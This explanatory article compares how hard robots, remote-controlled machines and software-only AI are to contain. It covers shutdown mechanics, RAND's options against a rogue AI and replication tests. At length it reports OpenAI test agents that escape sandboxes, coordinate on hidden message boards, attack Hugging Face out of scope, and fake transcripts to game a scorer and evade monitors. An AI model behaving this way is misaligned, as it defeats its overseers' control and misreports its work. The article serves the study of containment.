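# Whether robots and remotely controlled machines are easier or harder to contain than software-only AI

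## What containing a robot, a remote-controlled machine or a program involves

In AI safety, containment means keeping an AI system within limits that humans set, and being able to stop it and keep it stopped. People who discuss containment usually have programs in mind, such as chatbots or agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. But companies now also put AI models into humanoid robots, warehouse robots, cars and drones, and people control many other machines remotely. These machines may be easier to contain than a program, because a person can find them and switch them off, or harder, because they can take physical actions that nobody can undo.

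The comparison involves three kinds of system. A software-only AI acts only through computers and networks. An embodied AI senses and moves in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. A remotely controlled system is a machine that a human or program elsewhere directs over a radio, cable, mobile or satellite link.

Researchers differ slightly on which systems count as embodied AI. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define it as the overlap between classical robots and software agents. This excludes many industrial arms, which have a body but cannot reason, and chatbots, which can reason but have no body. They also admit that the term is partly a marketing device. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, reserve it for systems whose learned intelligence works in a closed loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, so a welding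 arm that repeats a stored motion is a robot but not embodied AI. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching Convergent Robotics, a research lab for the safety of such machines, prefer the term "physical AI". They require at least one actuator (a motor or other moving part) and some autonomy. They exclude any AI that acts through human intermediaries, so a program that persuades a person to carry a parcel across town counts as software-only.

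### Where the model runs

These categories overlap because a body and the model that controls it need not be in the same place. A humanoid clearing a kitchen table might run its model on a computer in its torso, or it might send camera images to a data centre and receive movement instructions back. It might also copy the hand movements of a worker wearing a headset in another city. A visitor to the kitchen could not tell these arrangements apart, but the robot would behave quite differently in each if someone unplugged the router.

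One product family already spans two of these arrangements. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the Gemini Robotics 2 models on 30 July. They include vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. One of these runs on the robot's own computer, while developers reach the family's reasoning model, ER 2, through Google Cloud, as SiliconANGLE reported. According to its product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, Google DeepMind made the onboard version because many robots have to work without network delay or without any internet connection. So far only a group of trusted testers has access to it.

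Running a robot's AI model on board and running it on a nearby server each have engineering advantages. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compares the response times of four models on a robot's computer and on nearby servers. The server with the best graphics processor responded up to about three times faster than the robot's computer, even including the time taken to send data over Wi-Fi. Running the model on board can also cut battery life by up to about 45 per cent, a figure the paper takes from earlier work. But a robot that relies on a server can lose its connection. Self-driving cars plan and carry out their driving on onboard computers for that reason, according to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new non-profit. Both designs will probably stay in use, so cutting the network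 will continue to affect different machines differently.

A robot whose model runs onboard keeps moving when its communications link is cut. The link may have delivered software updates and sent diagnostics back to the maker, but the robot never needed it to move. If the owner's stop command travels over the same link, cutting the link also prevents the owner from sending that command.

A robot controlled by a model in a data centre can keep moving briefly after it is cut off from the model, because such models usually send a short list of movements at a time. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) gives figures for one robot model, π0, which predicts 50 actions at a time. The robot carries out 16 of them at 20 per second, or 25 at 50 per second, before the model plans again, so it moves for 0.8 or 0.5 seconds on old information. If it ran through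 all 50, it would keep moving for 2.5 seconds or one second. What it does after that depends on the software on the robot itself.

Freezing is sometimes the wrong thing for that software to do. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), gives some examples. Holding still may be fine when the arm is moving through empty air, but it is a poor response when the arm is pressing hard on something. A robot that is pouring a liquid may have to tilt the container back before it stops. Engineers call the condition in which a stopped machine does the least harm its safe state, and somebody has to work it out in advance for each task.

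Unplugging the kitchen router disconnects one robot, but the model keeps running in the data centre. A single server can serve several robots, so the same model may still be controlling the others.

Some designs split control between the cloud and the robot. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the cloud sends general guidance about the task, and a smaller model on the robot uses current camera images to turn it into movements. The design copes well with the delays its developers tested, but they warn that a long disconnection can make even the general guidance invalid, and they want a local fallback for that case. Without one, cutting the network could leave a robot still moving competently toward an outdated goal.

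A human who controls a machine remotely is in much the same position as a model that does so. When the connection fails, which operators call lost link, the machine follows the routine its makers gave it, which might be to hover, land, return home or continue. The human can still take control of another machine.

Isolating the computer that runs a software-only AI stops the program from affecting anything outside, though it can keep calculating. Cutting a user's own connection does not have this effect. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the most powerful models run in company data centres, so turning off a phone does not turn them off.

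Robot makers have good commercial reasons to build machines that keep working through a bad connection, because customers will pay for them. But each improvement of that kind makes cutting the network a less useful way to stop the machine.

### Six questions, and who has to answer them

Anyone who wants to contain a system has to get past several obstacles, and getting stuck at one of the first five leaves the thing running or lets it start again. They make a short list of questions:

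1. Can anyone notice that the system has gone outside its limits?
2. Can they locate it?
3. Can they reach it, by hand or over a link?
4. Can they stop it?
5. Does it stay stopped?
6. What does stopping it cost?

A robot's body makes some misconduct easier to notice. Anyone in the building can see a robot in the wrong corridor, whereas a program's misconduct shows up in logs that somebody has to read. But watching a robot may not reveal the behaviour that matters. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites an experiment in which the language model Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and handed it to the user on request. A passer-by would have seen only a robot with a camera. Automatic monitoring also has less time to check a robot's actions than a program's. A program can usually wait while a second program checks its next step, but a walking robot may fall over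 if it waits. Alt and colleagues argue that monitoring methods will have to become much more efficient before they fit into control loops this fast.

A robot can be easy to locate but hard to reach. The manufacturer of a household robot may know its position to the metre and still have nobody who can get into the house. This is a minor problem with one robot, but with a fleet, meaning many machines that share software, an update service or a control centre, physical access determines how quickly the whole operation can proceed. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may take hands-on work across many warehouses, hospitals and homes. The alternative is a permanent network connection to every machine, which they point out creates security and privacy problems. An intruder can try to use the same connection that lets the owner stop a robot.

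Stopping a machine can be as simple as pressing a button, though standards distinguish several types of emergency stop, and the loose term "kill switch" covers both buttons on the machine and remote commands. Keeping it stopped is a separate task, because if the fault is in the software, a robot that somebody switches back on will repeat it, and so will every other machine running the same version. Going back to an earlier version is more complicated for a robot than for a chatbot, because the model has to match the body. *Physical AI*, a survey of concepts and techniques, warns that restoring old model weights is not a complete rollback if the robot keeps incompatible settings for turning outputs into movements.

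The party able to stop a system is often not the one it is harming. A robot's owner can refuse to charge it. A manufacturer may be able to use its update service to reach every machine it has sold, including those that now belong to someone else. A state can order the owner or manufacturer to act, or it can use force, but it seldom controls the machine directly. Bystanders can press a robot's stop button if they know where it is, or shut a door to block it, but they have no way to stop a model in a data centre.

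### What makes a system hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut, who works on AI safety, wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after officials at the British foreign ministry asked him roughly that question. He concentrates on the mechanics of shutdown and sets aside whether an AI would have an incentive to resist it, which people have studied with models and experiments. He lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree, and enough of any one can make it hard to unplug.

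Sourbut treats speed ("rapidity") and imperceptibility as two ways of failing to see the problem in time. If something gains power fast enough, even people with full access to the switch will be too late; his examples include flash floods and detonating explosives. People will also be too late to stop a slow process if its power grows unnoticed, or if everyone can see its power but nobody recognises the harm it is heading for. Sourbut is mostly thinking of growth in capability. For a robot, speed of damage is more pressing, because one machine does not become much more powerful in an afternoon, but a car can cross a junction before a remote operator has finished reading the alert.

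He uses "robustness" to mean redundancy. If a system has many points of failure, its opponents have to find and deal with every one. Software engineers build in redundancy on purpose and regard a single point of failure as a serious defect. They even plan for somebody cutting the power to some of their machines. A lone robot with an onboard model has almost no redundancy, because it has one battery and often one computer. A fleet of robots run by a replicated cloud service is as redundant as any other cloud service.

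Dependence makes a system harder to remove, as with banks that are too big to fail. People whose income or comfort depends on the system will resist its removal, so the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" includes groups with different interests. Sourbut expects the earliest trouble with AI to come from this dependence, as much through emotional attachment as through money. If he is right, giving AI a body could make the problem worse. The Physical AI Safety Institute suggests that people may be readier to trust and depend on a machine with a physical form, particularly one designed to be expressive.

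A system can defend itself with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection. It can use these against people who try to disable it, or hold them in reserve as a deterrent. A robot can also resist physically, for example by walking away.

Sourbut singles out expansionism, his word for replication, propagation and growth, because it tends to bring the other properties with it. Software and physical machines differ most in this property. Digital files are inherently copyable, and people will copy a useful model whether or not it does anything to spread itself. Researchers now measure how well current models can replicate unaided. Making another robot currently takes a factory, though Alt and colleagues consider the extreme case of robots that build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves.

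### A walking robot and a terabyte of weights

Some arithmetic shows how large the difference is. The numbers are illustrative and describe no particular product.

A robot that walks at 1.5 metres per second on a battery that lasts two hours can get at most 10.8 km away, and only if it walks in a straight line. If people start searching when the battery runs out, they have a circle of about 366 square kilometres to cover. If they start after 800 seconds, the robot is at most 1.2 km away and the circle is about 4.5 square kilometres.

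Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send a copy to another continent in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The original would stay where it was, and wiping it would not affect the copy. In the two hours that the robot's battery lasts, the connection could send nine copies one after another. If every copy also passed itself on at the same rate, there would be 512 in all, including the original.

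The example slightly overstates how easily a program can escape and how limited a robot's range is. A copy of the program needs a computer to receive it and expensive processors to run it, and an alert operator might notice a terabyte of data leaving the building. The robot could go further than 10.8 km if somebody recharged or transported it.

The more serious complication is that the robot contains software too. If its onboard model takes up 10 gigabytes and its mobile connection runs at 100 megabits per second, the weights could be copied out in the same 800 seconds. The 10.8 km limit on the machine therefore applies to the model only as long as no person or program copies the model elsewhere.

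### Two starting positions

One view is that a body confines an AI. A robot is in one place, runs on a battery that somebody has to charge, and can break. People can see it and put a fence around it. Replacing it takes factories, suppliers and service staff, a point Alt and colleagues themselves stress when they argue that robots will concentrate economic power in a few large firms. Robots are also still clumsy. The Physical AI Safety Institute puts the success rates in published research at around 80 to 90 per cent on controlled benchmarks, and concedes that today's leading AI systems could more easily get a human to do a physical task than do it through a robot. Programs have no comparable limits. *Can we just pull the plug?* goes further and argues that companies will hesitate to switch off a source of revenue, and that a smarter-than-human AI could have code running elsewhere before its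 operators noticed an escape. The escape argument is a prediction about systems more capable than people, but software is already easier to copy than a robot.

The opposing view is that AI is already hard to confine and that giving it a body makes the problem worse. At present, a program generally needs a person's help to cause physical harm. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a pending court case in which Google's Gemini allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. He got tired of waiting for the truck and went home. A capable robot could act without such a person. Physical harm is also often irreversible, so engineers' usual remedy of restoring an earlier version of the software would not undo an injury. Alt and colleagues add that a robot with access to its own hardware might remove its safety devices.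 Running the model on the robot also removes a protection that chatbot companies rely on, which is that users can only send requests to a model on a secure remote server. Someone who has the robot also has the model, and can try to hack or retrain it.

People disagree partly because they are comparing different things. Those who think a body confines an AI tend to compare a robot with a program, while those who think a body makes containment harder compare an AI that has a body with the same AI without one. The first comparison makes sense if a modest model exists only on the robot, and the robot then looks easier to contain. If the model also runs in a data centre, it can spread as easily as it could without the body, and the body also lets it act physically.

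The two sides also weigh different failures. A robot could injure someone in the first three seconds even if a bystander stops it within ten. A program on a thousand computers might be impossible to stop for weeks but do no damage in that time. Which failure is worse depends on what the system does before someone stops it.

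## Software agents at OpenAI: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing. They were software-only AI running on computers OpenAI controlled, so nobody had to search a city or enter a house to reach them. OpenAI's staff could begin shutting down the tests as soon as they decided to, but they took weeks to make that decision.

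The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI explained in an August technical report that it ran the test without the safeguards it builds into its products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents got out.

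METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face. Each agent was a separate run of a model with its own task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

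Persistence mattered because some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. They believed the scorer would check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

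OpenAI's written instructions also limited each agent to using one specified flaw, but METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the reasoning of an agent that hesitated because Hugging Face was not its target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent carried on as though it had permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's staff saw none of this at the time because the company was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests.

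### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem well before the attack. In late May an internal team found an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

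OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One likely difficulty is that the agents were assigned to hack, so an alert about hacking did not necessarily mean anything had gone wrong.

The agents' traffic then overloaded the internal service, which failed late on 4 July. Staff investigating the failure the next day found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the message board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know that the board existed or what the communication between agents meant, although others in the company had known about it for weeks.

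OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

OpenAI stopped the agents and closed the route its staff knew about, but the agents found another. The rebuild also left the model unchanged. Some of the research model's training had taken place while the earlier message board and internet access existed, and OpenAI thinks training reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. Wiping the board therefore did not remove the model's tendency to build another.

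Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account published the same day that they "should have".

### The victim ended the attack

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one of its machines to administrator-level control of several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

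OpenAI did not deliberately help end the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, ended at about the same time early on 12 July. It does not know why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply but did not stop, because other agents were still running and could use what the earlier ones had posted. This fits Oliver Sourbut's point about redundancy, since losing the most important agents did not end the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

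Hugging Face responded to the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its own detection system detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort security alerts. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. Commercial AI models blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers.

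After all that work, Hugging Face still could not tell which model had attacked it. If its staff had caught a robot in the building, they would have had the machine in front of them, probably with a maker's name on it. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems but could not shut them down, while OpenAI, which could have shut them down at any time, did not know that it needed to.

On 17 July OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

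### From the alert to the stop

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials for an internal OpenAI service. This alert led OpenAI to its own agents, although it did not concern the attack on Hugging Face. Agents were still running in other tests, and some had started breaking into OpenAI's research network. They continued while staff investigated. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account. At 17:34 another agent solved the hacking task that OpenAI had set it, and three minutes later staff began stopping the runs.

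The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint.

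The dates and times in OpenAI's report make it possible to separate the delay in noticing from the time that stopping took.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the first sighting of forbidden internet access (late May) to the first runs stopped on 19 July | more than seven weeks |
| From the network-scanning alert (27 June) to the first runs stopped | 22 days |
| From the first internal data taken from Hugging Face (11 July) to the alert of 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
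| From that alert to the first runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From the first runs stopped to the shutdown of the last version of the research model that staff found (29 July) | 10 days |

Staff spent most of the five and a half hours investigating. OpenAI describes no resistance when they ended the runs, and they did not need anyone else's permission or help. Although OpenAI owned the computers, staff had no single switch for stopping the tests. They did not block the test from starting again until 20 July, and OpenAI has since been building a tool that can find and halt every test of a given type across the company.

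These times come almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans for improvement. Hugging Face's disclosure independently supports the dates on its side, but no outsider has confirmed how quickly OpenAI acted on 19 July or what OpenAI's staff knew in May.

### What remained after the stop

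Staff still had a lot to clean up after the runs ended. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They later rebuilt the compromised systems from scratch.

On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's internal storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first model on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended, would not have prevented this, because the agents on the second model needed only the files.

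OpenAI also had to find every version of the research model. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used its family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the model and others derived from it. Staff later found one more saved version, which had been in light use, and OpenAI shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI told METR that it had encrypted the model and cut off its own researchers' access. The search took place within one company, which knew where its computers were and wanted to find every copy.

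Some of what the agents left behind was on other people's computers. The agents had stored files in a user's account on an outside service, taken over a customer's application on the cloud provider Modal, and left programs on Hugging Face's servers to carry out their instructions. OpenAI could stop the agents from sending instructions, but the owners had to clean those machines.

A program that needs no further instructions is even harder to deal with. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed in July 2026 that a software package published by one of its models had run on 15 outside systems. Once such a package is on someone else's computer, it can run even if the model that wrote it is switched off. In this respect, harm from software is more like a physical injury than the usual contrast between them suggests, because stopping the cause does not reverse the effect.

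OpenAI's report describes no case of an agent copying a model's weights to an outside computer. If an agent had done this, OpenAI would have faced the problem of stopping an AI spread over many computers, which the research organisation RAND has studied.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it monitors its agents and how its staff respond to alerts. Its monitors examine the agents' actions and their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

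Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert should continue only if somebody can show that the alert is mistaken. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody thought it needed to be stopped. If staff had received the alert of 19 July at once and treated it as severe, they would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

Thirty minutes is still a long time at the speed these agents worked. They first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and 26 minutes later the company's credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. If the break-in had been the first sign of trouble, a notice that took half an hour, followed by half an hour of checking, would have come too late to prevent that. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when the people it pages do not respond,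 and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents had been back on the internet since 8 July and wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail when it made this claim, and it says it used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If those improvements went into the system it now uses, the July attack is an unusually easy test for that system. A page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had failed to act on 27 June.

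The monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that the agents had worked out how to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained such fakes. The fakes it found were small, obvious trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. Either way, such monitoring would work less well on a model that also hid its intentions in its chain of thought.

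### What it cost OpenAI to stop

After the attack, OpenAI stopped much more than the test that had caused it. In August it announced a pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company moved staff to security and safety work, and reported significant cost and delay to its research. It paused training again in September. No outside body had to track down a machine or force its way in. A company that owns the computers can pause training whenever it is willing to accept the cost and delay.

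Shutting down the research model was easier for OpenAI because only a small number of its own staff had used it, so no customer lost a service. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did have customers, stayed in use, and METR's investigators used it to analyse the transcripts of the attack. OpenAI had a safety argument for treating the two models differently, since the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol runs with protections that were missing from the test. It found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in ExploitGym. The July shutdown is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a company would switch off a model that millions of people were using.

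## RAND's options for stopping an AI spread over many computers

OpenAI could shut down its agents because they ran on computers it owned. If an AI had copied itself onto computers belonging to thousands of people and companies, no single owner could shut down every copy. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by RAND physical scientist Michael Vermeer, examines what the US government could try in such a case. Vermeer uses "rogue AI" for a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or probably will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

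He considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. He examines electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown, and AI programs built to fight the rogue one. He leaves out cutting the power to a data centre, which is too local, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He thinks the measures he left out are probably critical to an overall strategy, so his mostly discouraging results apply only to the most extreme responses.

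### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and other conductors below. The pulse would be used to destroy the computers the AI runs on, or the power and communications equipment they depend on. E1, a very fast and intense part of the pulse, is the greatest threat to electronics. A slower part, E3, can do catastrophic damage to the power grid.

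E1 can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, and beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the field. In a conductor one centimetre long, the field produces about 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which can be enough to ruin small components. But the AI's computers would be indoors. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, which would leave about 50 volts in the same conductor. Masonry and concrete protect less, though still significantly, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Long cables pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse might cripple the power grid but leave many servers undamaged. Vermeer doubts that anyone could find out the effect without setting off such a pulse.

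Each explosion would produce a strong pulse, above 75 per cent of the peak, over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. The military would have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown length of time to recover after each one. Copies of the AI on the rest of the land would be exposed to a weaker pulse or none.

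Vermeer also warns that the AI might restore itself from backups or continue to act through shielded robots. A shielded robot with an onboard model would not need a working data centre. The people fighting the AI would lose much of their own power, communications and computing. Other nuclear-armed states could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. He thinks that if the government knew where the AI was running, it would do better to cut the power to those data centres, or even to a whole region.

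### Shutting down the internet

Without the internet, the AI would struggle to send copies of itself to new computers or coordinate its existing copies. But the internet consists of many independently run networks with a lot of spare connections between them, so it can't be shut off from one place. Vermeer looks at three ways to disrupt it, which the government could combine.

One option is to interfere with the border gateway protocol, which networks use to share information about the addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their route announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI might also set up its own routes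 through smaller and private networks.

The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks like an easier target. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many other computers keep copies of the records, though, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. Even then, a program that had stored the numerical addresses could carry on without the names. People rely on names much more than programs do, so a shutdown could hamper the response to the AI more than it hampered the AI.

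The government could also cut the internet's physical connections. More than 1,000 exchange points link networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disconnecting all of them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, but traffic is concentrated in a few places. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Connections within countries, satellite links and the private cables of large technology companies would remain.

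A slower internet would hinder the AI's copying much more than its communication. The one-terabyte model in the earlier example took 800 seconds to copy at 10 gigabits per second. Over a surviving link of 100 megabits per second, it would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. An instruction of a few kilobytes would still arrive in under a second. Damaging the large cables could therefore slow the spread of new copies considerably while existing copies continued to coordinate.

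An internet shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, the armed forces and the control systems of power and water plants. Robot owners could no longer send stop commands over the internet. Every existing copy of the AI would remain in place, and someone would still have to organise finding and deleting them without the internet.

### Sending other AI programs after it

Vermeer's last option is to release AI programs that spread from computer to computer the way the rogue AI does. He describes two kinds, and neither exists yet.

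"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power so that the rogue AI had less. They would not remove the rogue AI, and they would also slow down the computers for their owners. Vermeer would prefer them to have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

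A "hunter/killer AI" would instead look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to be good at breaking into computers, strong enough to defeat an adaptable opponent, and still under human control. Vermeer suspects it may be impossible to make the hunter both strong enough and controllable, because the restrictions that keep it under control could also make it lose. Its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, an important advantage over the rogue AI, which would have to steal computing power wherever it could. But if they lost control of the hunter, it too would be spreading over other people's computers.

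Vermeer thinks AI tools are the most likely of the three options to work, though he calls them highly speculative. He suggests using them first, then restricting the internet to limit further spread, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. This order makes sense because the tools need the network to reach infected computers, but the rogue AI could use the same network while they work.

Overall, he concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread around the world. Governments that had planned together in advance could use faster and more local measures, because none would have to act alone. But he puts most weight on preventing the situation.

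### How close current models are to spreading themselves

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models on skills they would need in order to replicate, such as obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, and keeping a copy running. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

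The tests cover separate parts of the job in simplified settings, often with simulated versions of outside services, so these figures do not mean that a model could replicate itself 60 per cent of the time. A model that escaped would have to do all the parts in sequence without anyone noticing. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep access to the computers. The Institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself.

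In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which reports how often an agent instructed to replicate broke into another computer on a test network and left a working copy of a model there. A copy could then repeat the process on a further computer.

| Model directing the attempt | Attempts that produced a working copy |
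|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15%, or 33% without refusals |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |

Opus 4.5 took full control of the target computer in all 37 runs where it did not refuse the task, but produced a working copy in only six. That fits the Institute's finding that models struggled with the later stages. Opus 4.6, the next version, did far better.

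The Claude and GPT models in the Palisade experiment copied Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. They did not copy themselves because their own weights stay on their owners' servers. To spread, a closed frontier model would first have to steal its own weights, which the experiment did not test, but a model with public weights would not need to. The Institute's report cites outside data showing that the best open models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, most abilities that worry people in closed models will soon be available in open models, which no company can recall.

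Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in Palisade's study, thinks AI agents would find it much harder to copy themselves outside a test. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* relays his comment that the test networks were "like soft jelly". Palisade had put security flaws in them for the agents to find. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real servers, so the weakness of the test networks is no longer much reassurance that agents would fail to break into real ones. OpenAI's agents did not install copies of their model on those servers.

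O'Reilly also expects companies to notice the copying, because each copy would mean sending something like 100 gigabytes across the network. At one gigabit per second, someone would have about 13 minutes to spot the transfer and stop it, less than the half hour that OpenAI now allows its staff to check an alert. An automatic limit on large transfers could stop it in time, but many of the computers an AI might use would not have one.

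Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that other experts worry more about criminals who use such agents than about an AI that escapes by itself. A criminal could provide some of what the Institute's models had trouble getting, such as a stable place to run. That would make the AI harder to remove, although police could at least look for the criminal.

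Vermeer's scenario still goes far beyond these results, since no test has shown a model spreading worldwide and staying there while skilled people tried to remove it. But the 2025 judgement that real-world replication was unlikely needs updating, because it predates both Opus 4.6 and the attack on Hugging Face.

### Switches for data centres and chips

Efforts to stop an AI are more likely to work while it still runs in a few known places. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. They also found that the companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A government with a working shutdown mechanism could therefore still use it too late.

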